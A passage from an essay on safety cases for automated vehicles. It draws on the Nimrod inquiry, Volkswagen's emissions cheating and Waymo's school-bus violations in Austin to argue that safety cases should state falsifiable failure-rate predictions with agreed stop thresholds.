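In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had completed a safety case for the Nimrod about a year and a half earlier. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. They left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and misjudged the hazard that probably caused the fire. An independent adviser still endorsed their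 work.

Supporters reply that only the manufacturer knows the system well enough to write the argument. A regulator that designed all the tests would miss failures peculiar to one design, and manufacturers can cheat on fixed tests. Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them. The UN rules also require external audits, tests chosen by the authority and reports from the road, so approval doesn't depend on the manufacturer's argument alone.

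That answers part of the criticism. Outside auditors help only if they know enough to disagree, and the case of the Nimrod's adviser shows that formal independence is not enough. Reports from the road are the stronger safeguard, but they can expose a bad safety case only if it contains a definite prediction. Ten failures in the first 10,000 cases would discredit the claim that a vehicle fails to yield less than once in 10,000 times, but almost no report could discredit the claim that it "yields safely at junctions".

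An authority could therefore require each safety case to include such predictions, along with the figures that would make the manufacturer restrict or stop the service. After about 20 violations, the Austin school district asked Waymo to keep its cars away from school buses, and Waymo refused. If the two sides had agreed on a limit beforehand, they would have argued about the number before any car had passed a bus.
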